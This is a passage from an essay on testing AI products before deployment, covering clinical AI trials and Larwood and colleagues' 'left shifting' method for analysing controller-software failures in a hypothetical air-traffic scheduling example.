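There is little public evidence of how well AI products meet such requirements, and what exists is not reassuring. NHTSA found that Autopilot, one of the most closely watched AI products in the world, led to foreseeable misuse. Hundreds of hospitals adopted Epic's first sepsis model before outside researchers showed how few cases it caught. A general-purpose chatbot can give medical advice to millions of people without undergoing the tests for medical devices, as long as its developer does not market it for that purpose. Bean and colleagues recommend systematic testing with human users before anyone deploys such systems in public health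 care.

Deployers can fill part of the gap before they buy. *Safety and Precision AI for a Modern Digital Health System* recommends that hospitals try software on their own clinical scenarios, run usability tests and arrange trial deployments. It warns that buying software without these checks can create new risks, because the software may not fit the place where people will use it. A trial on the invented ward would have shown within a few nights that one nurse could not answer every alert. But a small hospital may lack the staff to run a good trial, and every hospital that buys the same product would have to repeat work the developer could have done once.

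### Following one recommendation through an air-traffic team

Larwood, Sutton and Cockburn (2025), in *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy*, propose a way to do some of this work early, while changing the design is still cheap. "Left shifting" means moving an activity towards the start of a project's timeline. The researchers, who work for the engineering firm Synoptix, give five steps:

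1. Draw a diagram of what the person and the system each do, and in what order.
2. Mark every point at which one passes something to the other.
3. Apply a general list of possible failures to each of these points.
4. Rewrite each failure in terms of the particular job.
5. Trace its causes back through the diagram and its effects forward.

Compiling the list of failures involves examining each exchange between person and machine in two ways. The first covers the machine's behaviour, including whether its output is accurate, whether it stays stable when the input changes slightly, and whether it degrades gracefully in unfamiliar conditions. The second covers how the person uses the output, classified as use, misuse, abuse or disuse.

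Their example is an imaginary airport where software recommends changes to the runway schedule. A pilot asks to make an unplanned landing. The controller and the software each assess the situation and work out where to fit the aircraft into the sequence, and the controller then follows either her own plan or the software's. A December 2023 incident inspired the example. A controller with a heavy workload missed a chance to land an aircraft sooner after its pilot had declared a fuel emergency.

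When the software shows its recommendation, one general failure is that the person can't understand it in time. Here, the controller sees a landing sequence that makes no sense to her. The immediate effect is that she gains nothing from the software. If this keeps happening, she may stop reading the recommendations, which Larwood and colleagues class as disuse. Or she may accept a sequence she doesn't understand, which is misuse. They trace the failure to two possible causes. The software may be working with data at the edge of what its designers planned for, or small changes in the input may keep altering the sequence.

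One design fault can produce opposite errors in different controllers, or in the same controller on different days. A developer that looked only for overreliance might add a warning not to trust the software too much, which would encourage controllers to ignore the software without making its output intelligible. The paper suggests telling controllers when the software reaches the limits of its design, making its output easier to understand, training controllers to trust it appropriately, and watching for unusual patterns in how often they accept its advice.

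Ignoring the recommendation is not always disuse. If an aircraft is short of fuel, and the controller needs 40 seconds to understand the recommendation but only 30 to make an equally good plan herself, she is right to ignore it. It becomes disuse if she keeps ignoring the software after the developer has fixed the problem, or if she ignores a sequence much better than her own.

The method also handles abuse poorly. It involves checking whether the user intends to use the output as the designer intended, which treats abuse as something the user does. In the 1997 sense, the abuse would be the airport's decision to give an already overloaded controller an extra screen to interpret. A diagram of only the controller and the software omits that decision. Adding the managers who set her workload, as STPA does, would help.

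Larwood and colleagues say that their airport example does not describe a real air traffic control system. They report no test of whether the method finds errors that designers would otherwise miss. A fair test could give several teams the same unfinished design, have only some of them use the method, and compare each team's predictions with the mistakes that controllers then made in a simulator. It would also have to measure how long the analysis took, because a team may not use a method that doesn't fit its schedule.
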